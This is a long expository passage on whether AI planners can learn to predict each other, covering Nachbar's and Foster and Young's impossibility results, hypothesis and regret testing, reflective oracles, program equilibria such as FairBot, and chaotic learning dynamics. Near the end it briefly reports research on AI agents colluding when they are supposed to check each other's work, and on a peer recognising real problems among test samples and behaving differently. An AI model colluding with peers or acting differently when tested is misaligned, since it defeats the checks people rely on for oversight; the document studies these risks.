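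Adding more complicated strategies to the set only makes the best response more complicated too. A planner that prepares for every peer up to some level of complexity may have to exceed that level to act on its forecasts, and a peer that prepared the same way would then be unprepared for it. In the version published the following year, Nachbar (1997) described the result as each player choosing a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the theorem to a wider class of conditions.

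Nachbar's theorem removes a reason for expecting learning to succeed, but Nachbar was careful not to claim that learning must fail, or even that failure is likely. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) argues that the theorem's learning requirement is too strong, because players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies, not every strategy in the set. With this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Wyeth and colleagues also use reflective oracles to construct a general solution to the grain of truth problem.

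### Matching pennies with unknown tastes

Nachbar's players are Bayesians with particular kinds of belief, so a cleverer learning method might still succeed. Foster and Young proved a result that holds for any beliefs and any way of learning from observed play. They got it by hiding the players' payoffs from each other. In their version of matching pennies, the players win treats instead of dollars:

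| | B plays Heads | B plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays Heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| A plays Tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milk shake |

Each player knows how much it likes each treat and how much it minds paying, but not the other player's preferences. They play once a day. For now, we assume that both care only about today's result.

Suppose B has alternated Tails and Heads over the first ten days, ending on Heads. A might forecast Tails for day 11 and so play Tails. But if B is also a good forecaster, B will expect this and play Heads, and A's forecast will be wrong. The same problem arises whenever a forecast leads one player to a definite choice. If the other player forecasts well, they will foresee that choice, and, as in the dollar version, no pair of definite choices suits both players. Both can therefore forecast well only if at least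 one is randomising and the other knows it.

A rational player randomises only when its two options are worth exactly the same to it. Say that the first ten days lead B to forecast that A will play Heads with probability 0.127. Writing *u* for B's satisfaction with each outcome, B will randomise only if

0.127 *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy shake).

The left side is B's expected payoff from playing Heads, and the right side is B's expected payoff from playing Tails. This equality is hard to satisfy. Suppose that buying either treat lowers B's satisfaction by one unit, eating the chips raises it by one unit, and drinking the coke raises it by *c* units. Heads is then worth −0.127 + 0.873 = 0.746, and Tails is worth 0.127*c* − 0.873. These are equal only if *c* is about 12.748. If B likes coke a little less than that, B will certainly play Heads,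 and if a little more, Tails.

With these numbers, B is indifferent only when its forecast is exactly 2/(*c* + 3), where *c* is B's taste for coke. A does not know B's tastes, so A's behaviour can depend on them only through what B has already done. B's forecast of A must reflect this, so it can depend only on B's initial beliefs and the history of play. Ten days of play have 1,048,576 possible histories, so B has at most that many possible forecasts, and each makes B indifferent for only one value of *c*. If *c* is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that it equals one of those values is zero. The probability remains zero when we include every later day, because the possible histories can still be listed one by one.

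So with probability one, neither player is ever indifferent, and both make definite choices every day. One of them loses each day. If the treats are worth about the same to both players, the loser must have given the opponent's actual choice a probability of roughly 50% or less, so one player's forecast is off by about half every day, forever.

James Jordan used this argument in 1993 to show that short-sighted players cannot learn to play a mixed equilibrium, whatever they believe. Foster and Young pointed out that, by the same argument, at least one of the players cannot learn to predict the other.

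Jordan had also studied players who draw the correct conclusions about each other's likely tastes from everything they have seen. Their beliefs approach an equilibrium. B may be right, for example, that half of all the opponents who could have produced this history would now show Heads, but the opponent B faces has particular tastes and will show one face for certain. A planner could likewise have accurate statistics about peers in general and still mispredict the one it faces.

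### The theorem and its assumptions

Foster and Young define learning to predict in terms of average error. Let *p*ₜ be a player's forecast for round *t* and *q*ₜ the probabilities the opponent really uses in that round. The player learns to predict if, in almost every possible course of the game,

(1/*T*) × Σ |*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ|² → 0 as *T* → ∞,

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to *T*. In words, the mean-square error goes to zero.

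This standard allows large errors if their share of the rounds shrinks towards zero. A player whose forecast is completely wrong in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, but otherwise perfect, still learns to predict, because these mistakes make up 10% of the first 100 rounds and only 1% of the first 10,000. But the standard doesn't allow small errors that persist. If a player is wrong by 0.1 in every round, the mean-square error stays at 0.01 and the player never learns to predict, although many people would be happy with such forecasts.

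The theorem is that, for almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. It rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly opposed interests | Two players start from a game in which one's gain is the other's loss | Games in which the players want to coordinate |
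| Fully mixed equilibria | Every equilibrium of that game gives every action some probability | Games with a stable pair of definite choices |
| Private payoffs | Chance adds a small amount from a continuous range to each payoff, once, before play starts, and each player sees only its own | Working out the equilibrium in advance |
| Exact optimisation | After every history, each player's strategy is the best possible given its forecasts | Settling for almost the best |
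| Discounting | Later payoffs count for less than earlier ones, by any fixed factor | Players who value the distant future as much as today |
| Learning from actions alone | Forecasts depend only on what the players have seen each other do | Reading a peer's code |

The assumption about private payoffs seems realistic for planners with different owners. A logistics company's planner, for example, would rarely know exactly what a day's delay costs a competitor. The last assumption is less likely to hold for AI systems than for people, because developers could let planners inspect each other.

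### What changes when players are patient

Jordan's argument covered only players who ignore the future. Patient players can also learn by experimenting and looking for long patterns. They might settle into arrangements without randomness, such as taking turns to win, which could be predictable. Most of Foster and Young's proof deals with these possibilities. They assume that both players learn to predict each other, and show that this would imply something that has probability zero.

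1. If both players learn to predict, there must eventually be a long stretch of rounds in which both sets of forecasts are almost exactly right.
2. Each player can secure roughly zero by tossing a fair coin, and the players' gains add up to roughly zero. If their forecasts are accurate, neither can expect to make much more than zero from then on.
3. Suppose A were almost certain to show Heads in some round of the stretch. B would foresee this, win that round, and toss a fair coin afterwards, which would earn B more than step 2 allows. A must therefore be randomising, and by the same reasoning so must B, in every round of the stretch.
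4. A player that is willing to randomise throughout the stretch must be indifferent between showing Heads every time and showing Tails every time. As in the short-sighted case, this requires an exact coincidence among its payoffs.

The last step is harder than it was with the treats, because what a patient player does after the stretch also depends on its payoffs, which complicates the equation. Foster and Young handle this by making the stretch very long. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after the first 50 rounds makes up only about 0.5% of the total. Later rounds then matter too little to stop the advantage of Heads over Tails from rising as A's payoffs from Heads rise. The advantage can equal zero for at most one value, and the probability of drawing that value at random is zero.

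When players are short-sighted, at least one player's forecast is badly wrong in every round. The result for patient players is weaker. Foster and Young wrote in their manuscript that a forecast is bad in almost every period, but in the published abstract they wrote only "a positive fraction of the time", which could be a small fraction.

Young later wrote in *Understanding Strategic Learning through Game Theory and Agent-Based Modeling* (2008) that learning itself creates the difficulty, because each player's learning complicates what everyone else has to learn. In his account, a rational player's behaviour can become so complex that other rational players cannot learn it.

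### Averages that an observer can predict

A third party can still find regularities. For example, after 990 rounds, the two players who each expected a biased coin have completed 44 runs, and the four combinations of faces have come up in 23%, 24%, 26% and 27% of rounds. A has shown Heads exactly half the time and B 52% of the time. Someone who saw only these totals would think that two people had been tossing fair coins, as the equilibrium requires, and each player thinks this about the other.

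An observer who looked at the order of play could do much better by predicting that A will show the same face as last time. This rule would be right in 967 of the 989 rounds after the first, or 98%. B never notices the pattern because B is sure that A's tosses are independent. A player that did notice would start to exploit the pattern and so change it, but an observer outside the game can predict A's tosses without affecting them.

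Stable averages are not guaranteed. In matching pennies, fictitious play always converges to the equilibrium frequencies, but Nachbar cites examples by Lloyd Shapley, with more than two actions, in which the frequencies never converge. Play in these examples follows cycles that an analyst would notice at once but the players miss. Other learning rules can produce chaos. Whether a reviewer could forecast a systemic outcome from averages therefore depends on the game and on how the planners learn.

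### Which games the theorem covers

The theorem's main setting is close to pure conflict, unlike most dealings between planners. If one action is best for a player whatever the others do, it stays best after small changes in the player's payoffs, so a peer that knows roughly what the player wants can predict that choice. Two planners that both want to use the same data format may have trouble settling on one, but once they have, neither has a reason to surprise the other.

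In a corollary, Foster and Young extend the result to any finite game, with any number of players. If chance adds normally distributed amounts to the payoffs, there is a positive probability that somebody never learns to predict. This is partly because a normal distribution can produce changes of any size, so chance could turn any game into something like matching pennies. The probability might be tiny, and the corollary gives little idea of how often prediction would fail in practice.

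### Learning rules that settle for almost the best

The proof depends most on the assumption that players optimise exactly. A perfectly rational player that gains a millionth of a cent by showing Heads will show Heads every time. Real planners are unlikely to be so exact, and the result changes if players can deviate slightly from the optimum.

Suppose that a player's chance of showing Heads rises smoothly with the advantage of Heads over Tails. Under one common formula, with its scale set to 10 cents, the player shows Heads 52.5% of the time if Heads is worth one cent more than Tails, 73% if it is worth 10 cents more, and almost always if it is worth a dollar more. The player can then randomise without being exactly indifferent. When the advantage is one cent, the player loses less than half a cent a round compared with always showing Heads. Each player's behaviour also varies continuously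 with its forecast, so some pair of forecasts must be correct for both players at once, for the same reason that a correct public forecast of the crop price exists.

The players still have to find those forecasts. Foster and Young proposed a way in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003). In the simplest version, each player adopts a hypothesis about the opponent, such as "B shows Heads 60% of the time", and plays a smoothed best response to it. The player keeps to that strategy while recording a fixed number of rounds, then tests the hypothesis against the record. If B showed Heads 57 times in 100 rounds, A keeps the hypothesis. If B showed Heads 48 times, A may reject it and pick a new one at random, because a count that low would occur only about 1% of the time if the hypothesis were true.

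Hypothesis testers learn where the biased-coin players failed, partly because they use the same probabilities for long periods, which gives their opponents something fixed to learn. When both players use fictitious play, they adjust after every round, so neither faces an opponent with a fixed bias. Hypothesis testers also choose new hypotheses at random, which keeps them from repeating the same cycle of reactions to each other.

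*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* proves that, for any small number ε, a suitable version of the rule keeps the players in an approximate equilibrium, with each within ε of its best possible payoff, at least 1 − ε of the time. The players need no prior knowledge of one another's payoffs or strategies. In an earlier version of the paper, Foster and Young also showed that every player whose best response depends on the others learns to predict them to within ε. This does not contradict their impossibility theorem, which is about prediction errors that shrink to zero among players who optimise exactly.

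A later rule, from Foster and Young (2006), *Regret testing*, reaches equilibrium without forecasting opponents. A player does not watch its opponent and need not even know that it has one. It follows one strategy for a long period, occasionally trying an action at random. At the end of the period, it checks whether any action did noticeably better in these trials than its usual strategy did. If so, it switches to a new strategy, with some chance of picking any of those available. Otherwise it keeps its current one. In any finite game for two players, with suitable settings, both players are within ε of their best payoffs with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late time. Equilibrium therefore does not prove that players can predict each other.

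Random choice seems hard to do without. Foster and Young cite a 2005 theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showing that no rule that ignores the opponent's payoffs and uses only a limited stretch of past play is certain to bring players' round-by-round behaviour to an approximate equilibrium and keep it there in every finite two-player game. The theorem does not rule out regret testing, because a player's current strategy depends on its earlier random draws as well as on recent play, and because the method gives only a high probability of being near equilibrium at any given time. The players cannot tell when they have found an equilibrium and will occasionally move away from it.

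In *Learning With Episodic Hypothesis Testing In General Games*, Yang and Wu (2025) combine hypothesis tests with exploration that becomes rarer as a player's payoff rises. They prove that play converges to approximate equilibria in general finite games and that the process favours some equilibria over others.

All these guarantees concern the long run, and learning may take a very long time. If two players each choose a probability of Heads in whole percentage points, they have 101 × 101, or 10,201, combinations to search. Ten players have about 10²⁰. A learning rule can use recent payoffs to guide its search, but its guarantee still depends on having some chance of trying every possible strategy. The guarantees also require the game to stay the same. If fuel prices or customer demand shift every few weeks, planners that learn this way may still be searching for one equilibrium when the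 next change moves it.

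## Constructions in which agents do predict each other

Foster and Young's hypothesis testers come close to predicting each other because they accept a nearly optimal payoff. Other researchers have kept the players fully rational and let them consult either each other's source code or an idealised device that answers questions about programs.

### An oracle that its own subjects can consult

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that instantly answers any question of a certain kind, even if no computer could work out the answer. A program that could ask an oracle what its opponent will do would not need to run the opponent, which would avoid the simulation regress. An ordinary oracle, such as one that reveals which programs halt, lets a program predict opponents that lack the oracle but not, in general, opponents that also use it.

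Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, got around this by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. A query to a reflective oracle names a program and a number *p*, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The program may toss coins and may itself consult the oracle. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, it answers yes.
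- If the probability is less than *p*, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, it may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

The third rule blocks the diagonal argument. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. Let *a* be the probability that the oracle returns yes. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*.

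1. If *a* were less than one half, the program would output 1 more than half the time. The oracle would then have to answer yes every time, which would make *a* equal to 1.
2. If *a* were more than one half, the program would output 1 less than half the time. The oracle would then have to answer no every time, which would make *a* equal to 0.
3. If *a* is exactly one half, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The third rule then applies, and the oracle may answer at random.

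The oracle must therefore answer yes or no with equal probability. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the oracle would, by the same reasoning, answer yes 30% of the time, and the program would output 1 with probability 0.7. In both cases the oracle is right about the program's probabilities, but nobody can foresee the output because it depends on the oracle's random answer.

An avoider that switches faces when the forecast passes 50% can defeat any published probability, but not a reflective oracle. The oracle only answers yes or no when asked whether the probability is above a given threshold. By varying the threshold, the avoider can narrow the forecast down to any precision. But it cannot reliably tell a forecast of exactly 50% from one slightly higher, because the oracle answers randomly when the forecast equals the threshold.

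### Playing games with the oracle

A player with two actions can use the oracle to find a best response. In matching pennies, A wants the faces to match, so A only needs to ask whether B will show Heads with probability above one half. If the answer is yes, A shows Heads. B asks the same question about A and shows the opposite face.

If the oracle always answered yes to A, A would always show Heads. B would then also get a yes and always show Tails, so the answer to A should have been no. If the oracle always answered no to A, the same contradiction would arise with Heads and Tails swapped. The answers are consistent only if both players show Heads exactly half the time and the oracle answers both at random. Neither player runs the other's program, so there is no infinite regress.

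Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium. They also proved the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the players play it.

The converse matters when a game has several equilibria. Suppose two planners each choose one of two data formats and benefit only if they choose the same one. Each asks whether the other will choose the first format with a probability greater than one half, and chooses that format if the answer is yes. Three patterns of answers satisfy all the rules:

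| Oracle's answer to both planners | What the planners do |
|---|---|
| Always yes | Both choose the first format |
| Always no | Both choose the second format |
| Yes half the time, independently | Each chooses at random, and they match half the time |

The definition does not favour one pattern over another. Planners that share an oracle do not have to choose among equilibria, because the shared oracle already determines the choice. If one planner's oracle always answered yes and the other's always answered no, each planner would confidently expect their actions to match, but they never would.

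### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

Nachbar argues that the best response to a set of strategies tends to fall outside the set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a simple example. In Kalai and Lehrer's prisoner's dilemma, the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider.

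Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build a much larger set that does not have this problem. It contains every strategy that a program can compute with the help of coin tosses and the oracle, which includes every strategy that an ordinary computer could follow. The construction has three steps:

1. List all the programs. Some of them never halt, and so never choose an action. The oracle assigns their missing probability to the available actions, so that every program yields a complete strategy.
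2. Give every strategy in the list some positive probability. A program with the oracle can compute forecasts that take all of these strategies into account, so the predictor is in the set too.
3. Compute a best response to those forecasts. A program can do this by asking the oracle which action is worth more, so the best response is also in the set.

A player that starts with these beliefs therefore assigns nonzero probability to whatever strategy a similar player will use, which satisfies the "grain of truth" condition in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

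The reflective oracle's randomness is essential. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that the best predictor of programs that use a deterministic oracle cannot itself be one of those programs. A program with a stronger oracle could compute that predictor, but the same problem would then arise for programs that use the stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is one of the programs it predicts.

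Wyeth and colleagues completed the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, a repeated game in which each player knows its own payoffs. They showed that if all the players start with these beliefs and best respond to them, play will almost certainly come to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, for any margin of error, however small. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up showing each face about half the time. This is surprising because a rational player never needs to randomise.

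### Players who do not know the game

Players may also not know the game itself, and then best responding to their beliefs can go wrong even if those beliefs contain a grain of truth. Suppose a planner suspects that using a certain port would bring a ruinous fine. It never uses the port, so it never discovers that there is no fine.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap by making the player explore. The player draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certain. It then updates its probabilities and draws again. A player that thinks there is a 20% chance the port is safe acts on that hypothesis in about one period in five.

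Leike and colleagues proved that players who use Thompson sampling over this kind of set converge to equilibrium in any computable game. Wyeth and colleagues give a more complete proof. For any small ε, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response approaches one. The game need not repeat, and the players need not know at the start that other players exist.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares a player's result only with the best result it can still achieve. If the fine is real and bankrupts the planner, all later strategies are equally good, so the planner counts as playing optimally. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that random exploration can incapacitate an agent in this way.

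### What "limit-computable" means

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle is limit-computable. This means a program can produce estimates that converge to the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is.

A simpler example is the question of whether a program will ever halt. We can run it, report "no" while it is running, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The reports will eventually be right and stay right, but we can never be sure that the latest "no" is final.

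To approximate the oracle, Leike and colleagues search through tables of possible answers. At stage *k*, each table covers the first *k* queries and gives each answer's probability to the nearest multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. The search runs the programs in those queries for *k* steps and rejects any table that already breaks the oracle's rules. The first ten queries alone have about 10³⁰ possible tables, and a table that passes one stage may fail a later one. A planner could stop the search at any time and use the current table, but it could not tell whether that table's answers were reliable.

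The convergence theorems have a similar gap. They guarantee that players will eventually be close to equilibrium, but they do not say when.

### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

Wyeth and colleagues explain that these results are consistent with Nachbar's theorem and Foster and Young's, despite the apparent conflict, because each theorem makes an assumption that does not hold here.

Nachbar's argument handles a random strategy by replacing it with a deterministic one that it might end up following. That deterministic strategy must also be in the players' strategy set. The reflective-oracle set meets Nachbar's other conditions, but it contains some random strategies without containing any such replacement for them.

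Wyeth and colleagues construct a strategy by numbering all the programs. In round 1, the strategy uses the oracle to find what program 1 is more likely to do, and does the opposite. In round 2 it does the same with program 2, and so on. The strategy therefore differs from every deterministic program in the list in at least one round.

Foster and Young's theorem and Wyeth and colleagues' theorem apply to different payoffs. The first holds for almost all payoffs drawn from a continuous range, while the second covers only games that a program can compute. There are only countably many programs, so a random draw from a continuous range has probability zero of producing such a game.

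Foster and Young's players fail to predict each other because they are never exactly indifferent between Heads and Tails. A reflective oracle makes exact ties possible. It fills in the missing probabilities of programs that never halt, which can shift the players' forecasts enough to make Heads and Tails equally good.

The restriction to computable payoffs matters little in practice, since any payoff that a computer stores is computable. The oracle is a much bigger assumption because its answers are already consistent with every program that uses it, including one with a peer's private payoffs written into its code. Foster and Young's players, by contrast, must predict each other from past actions alone.

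### Agents that also predict themselves

The players described so far forecast the world but treat their own choices as separate from it. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that forecast their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can use what it is about to do as evidence of what similar agents will do.

This matters in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same AI. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let *s* be the probability that one copy assigns to the other making the same choice. The first copy's expected payoff is 3*s* if it cooperates and *s* + 5(1 − *s*), or 5 − 4*s*, if it defects. Cooperating is therefore better if *s* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

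This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. One copy's choice does not cause the other's, so causal decision theory recommends defecting whatever the value of *s*. The two theories can recommend different actions even when given the same probabilities for what the other copy will do.

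Meulemans and colleagues proved that if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, they come to predict each other correctly and settle into what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to others' choices. These beliefs can be badly wrong about actions that the agent never takes. For example, an agent might believe that departing from its routine would be a sign that it lives in a terrible world. It would then never depart from the routine, so it would never learn that the belief was wrong.

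They also designed an alternative to the reflective oracle, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about the forecasts of a single ideal predictor, whose forecasts combine all the programs that consult it, with more weight on simpler ones. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not assign outputs to programs that never halt, but all the agents must start with the same beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

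### Programs that read each other's code

Agents can also predict each other without an oracle if they can read each other's source code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other players' programs as input and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, in which no player could do better by submitting a different program.

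Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give the example of CliqueBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submitted anything else against CliqueBot would face a defector and get at most 1, so each player does best to submit CliqueBot if the other does. But this cooperation is fragile, because two slightly different versions of CliqueBot would fail each other's test and both defect.

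*FairBot* is more tolerant. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) shows that two FairBots cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the argument for two identical copies. Let *P* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

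1. If there were a proof of *P*, FairBot would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true.
2. Step 1 follows from FairBot's code, so the formal system that FairBot uses can prove the statement "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true".
3. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof of *P* therefore exists. Both FairBots find it and cooperate.

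This version of FairBot can search forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that two FairBots also cooperate if they consider only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages.

However, an agent that can read its opponent's code cannot always predict what the opponent will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) pairs DupocBot, a FairBot with limited search, with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The paper proves that DupocBot always defects and CupodBot always cooperates in this pairing, whatever search limit they share, because neither finds a proof of what the other will do.

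The proof relies on symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and each proof into another of the same length, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would have a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would be defecting. So both must fail. CupodBot therefore cooperates and DupocBot defects, but neither can prove what the other will do. Raising both limits does not help, but an observer with a much higher limit than theirs could prove both facts.

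### Simulations that stop at random

It is hard to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, so Cooper and colleagues prefer programs that simulate their opponents. Two such programs could simulate each other forever unless something stops them. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying the result.

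When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops with probability ε at every call, so its average length is 1/ε calls. If ε is 0.1, the average is ten calls, and only about one chain in 200 exceeds 50. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the program it simulates, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld proved that this program also cooperates with FairBots that search for proofs.

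The random stop makes the program slightly exploitable. With ε at 0.1, it cooperates 10% of the time with an opponent that always defects. That opponent averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, still much less than the 3 it would get by submitting the same program.

With a third player, the average number of simulations can grow each round. If each program simulates both of the others unless it stops, and ε is 0.1, each call leads to an average of 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 new calls. The tenth round would then contain about 357 calls on average. The average total is finite only if ε is greater than one half.

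Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. Their programs can then achieve any outcome that gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. They also prove that without the shared list, simulation-based programs cannot achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

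### Many equilibria and no help with pure conflict

Letting players read each other's code creates new equilibria without removing the old ones. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium in which each player takes a definite action remains an equilibrium when players submit programs instead. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither player gains by replacing only its own. Many other outcomes are also possible, so planners with full access to each other's code may still have trouble choosing among equilibria.

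Letting players read each other's code does not make matching pennies more predictable. In any equilibrium, each player's average payoff is still zero. A program whose choice the opponent could work out would lose every round, so a sensible player submits one that chooses by a private coin toss, which the opponent cannot predict even after reading the code.

FairBots predict each other because each has a reason to be predictable. A FairBot gets cooperation only from opponents that can establish what it will do. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the FairBot theorem as a proof of concept, since programs can be transparent to each other in a way people cannot.

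### What real AI systems could approximate

Exact mutual prediction with a reflective oracle requires unlimited computation. Meulemans and colleagues suggest a practical counterpart, a neural network trained on records of agents predicting one another. It avoids the regress by forecasting directly, without simulating any agent. However, they expect that practical approximations will usually lack a grain of truth, and how much of the theory's benefit would remain is an open question.

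The shared oracle is harder to replace. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same one, though they speculate that the assumption might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Meulemans and colleagues call the shared oracle's effect "precomputed consistency" because the agents' forecasts agree before the agents interact.

Copies of one model probably come closest to sharing an oracle. Given the same information, they will tend to make the same forecasts, so two copies choosing a data format would probably expect the same format. But planners at different companies may run on different models, and even copies will have different instructions, histories and private data.

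Similarity also helps only when agents want to do the same thing. Given the same information and no randomness, 1,000 identical planners choosing between two roads would all take the same one. In matching pennies, two such copies would always show the same face, so the player that wins when the faces differ would lose every round and have a reason to stop behaving like its copy.

Real AI systems will seldom have full access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues note that an agent may be able to query another without seeing its internal workings, or may know only which family of models it belongs to. They prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other observes, such partial access leaves the possible outcomes the same as if neither could see anything. For example, an agent that tests a peer on 100 sample problems learns little if the peer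 can recognise the real problem and behave differently.

Partial access can help when it reveals something about behaviour. In experiments with simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. They do not welcome this result, because cooperation in their model stands for collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. People who rely on such checks may therefore want to limit what the agents can learn about one another.

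A planner may learn to predict part of a peer's behaviour even if it knows little about the peer's design. Kusum proved that an ideal predictor with a reflective oracle can learn a rule that covers only some of the data, even if no program could generate the rest. For example, if every second symbol in a sequence repeats the one before it, the predictor learns this pattern no matter how erratic the other symbols are. A planner might learn that a rival always restocks the day after a large sale, even if it cannot predict the sales.

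## Mathematical and numerical studies of many learners

Players with a shared reflective oracle start with forecasts that are consistent with one another, but most agents have to learn from experience. To study what happens when they all learn at once, researchers treat the group as a single dynamical system. They describe its state by each agent's current probabilities, apply a learning rule repeatedly, and see whether the state settles down, cycles or wanders.

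### Chaos and the prediction horizon

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, even though the system stays within bounds. It need not be random. Someone who knew its exact state and rule could forecast it forever, but nobody can measure a state exactly.

While an error is small, it grows roughly in proportion to *e*^(λ*t*), where *t* is time and λ is a growth rate called the Lyapunov exponent. The prediction horizon *T* is the time after which a small initial error has grown too large for a forecast to be useful:

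*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(tolerable error / initial error).

Suppose errors grow tenfold every 20 rounds, so that λ is ln(10)/20, or about 0.115. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of 10 percentage points in an agent's probabilities then has these horizons:

| Initial error (percentage points) | Prediction horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 rounds |
| 0.01 | 60 rounds |
| 0.001 | 80 rounds |

Making the error in the data a hundred times smaller extends the forecast by only 40 rounds. That accuracy may also be impossible to reach, because a forecaster who estimates the agents' probabilities by counting their actions needs about 10,000 times as many observations, and the agents will have changed their probabilities before the count is finished.

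How long 40 rounds take depends on how often the agents adjust. Pricing programs that update every minute finish 40 rounds in about 40 minutes, while firms that review their prices monthly take more than three years.

### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos when two players learn rock-paper-scissors by reinforcement, playing a move more often if it has done well. The growth rate of a move's probability equals the move's payoff against the opponent's current mix, minus the player's average payoff. If rock earns 0.2 more than average, its probability grows at a rate of 20% per unit of time. The players adjust smoothly and never forget.

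The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. In a tie, one player gains a small amount and the other loses the same amount. Sato and colleagues compare the game to two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, whose audience prefers sports to news, news to drama, and drama to sports. The gain in a tie then represents the advantage of a broadcaster that makes better programmes of every type.

In the runs below, player B always starts with a 50% chance of rock and 25% each of paper and scissors. Player A also starts with a 50% chance of rock, but its chance of paper varies from 1% to 5%, with scissors making up the rest. For chaotic runs, the table gives the time an error takes to grow tenfold, calculated from the Lyapunov exponents that Sato and colleagues report.

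| A's initial chance of paper | Tie pays 0 | Tie pays 0.25 | Tie pays 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Regular | 47 | 37 |
| 2% | Regular | 65 | 66 |
| 3% | Regular | 139 | 82 |
| 4% | Regular | Regular | 190 |
| 5% | Regular | Regular | Regular |

With a tie payoff of 0.25, changing A's starting strategy by one percentage point can switch play between chaotic and regular. Chaotic and regular paths are so finely interwoven that a forecaster with slightly imprecise data may not know which kind the players are on, or whether their play can be predicted only a short way ahead.

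Neither kind of path approaches the game's equilibrium, which is an even mix. Each player's average payoff still equals its equilibrium payoff in the long run, but payoffs vary more from round to round than they would in equilibrium.

### Games with many moves or many players

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random. Each player has 50 moves, and the payoffs come from a normal distribution. The players use a simplified form of experience-weighted attraction, a rule that economists have fitted to the behaviour of people in experiments. Each player keeps a score for every move and updates it after each round:

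new score = (1 − α) × old score + payoff against the opponent's current mix.

The probability of playing a move is proportional to *e*^(β × score). The parameter α measures memory loss. If α is 0.1, a payoff from ten rounds ago counts 35% as much as a new one. β, called the intensity of choice, sets how strongly the player responds to the scores. If β is 1, a move that scores one point more than another is 2.7 times as likely. Sato and colleagues' rule is the special case with no memory loss and very small steps.

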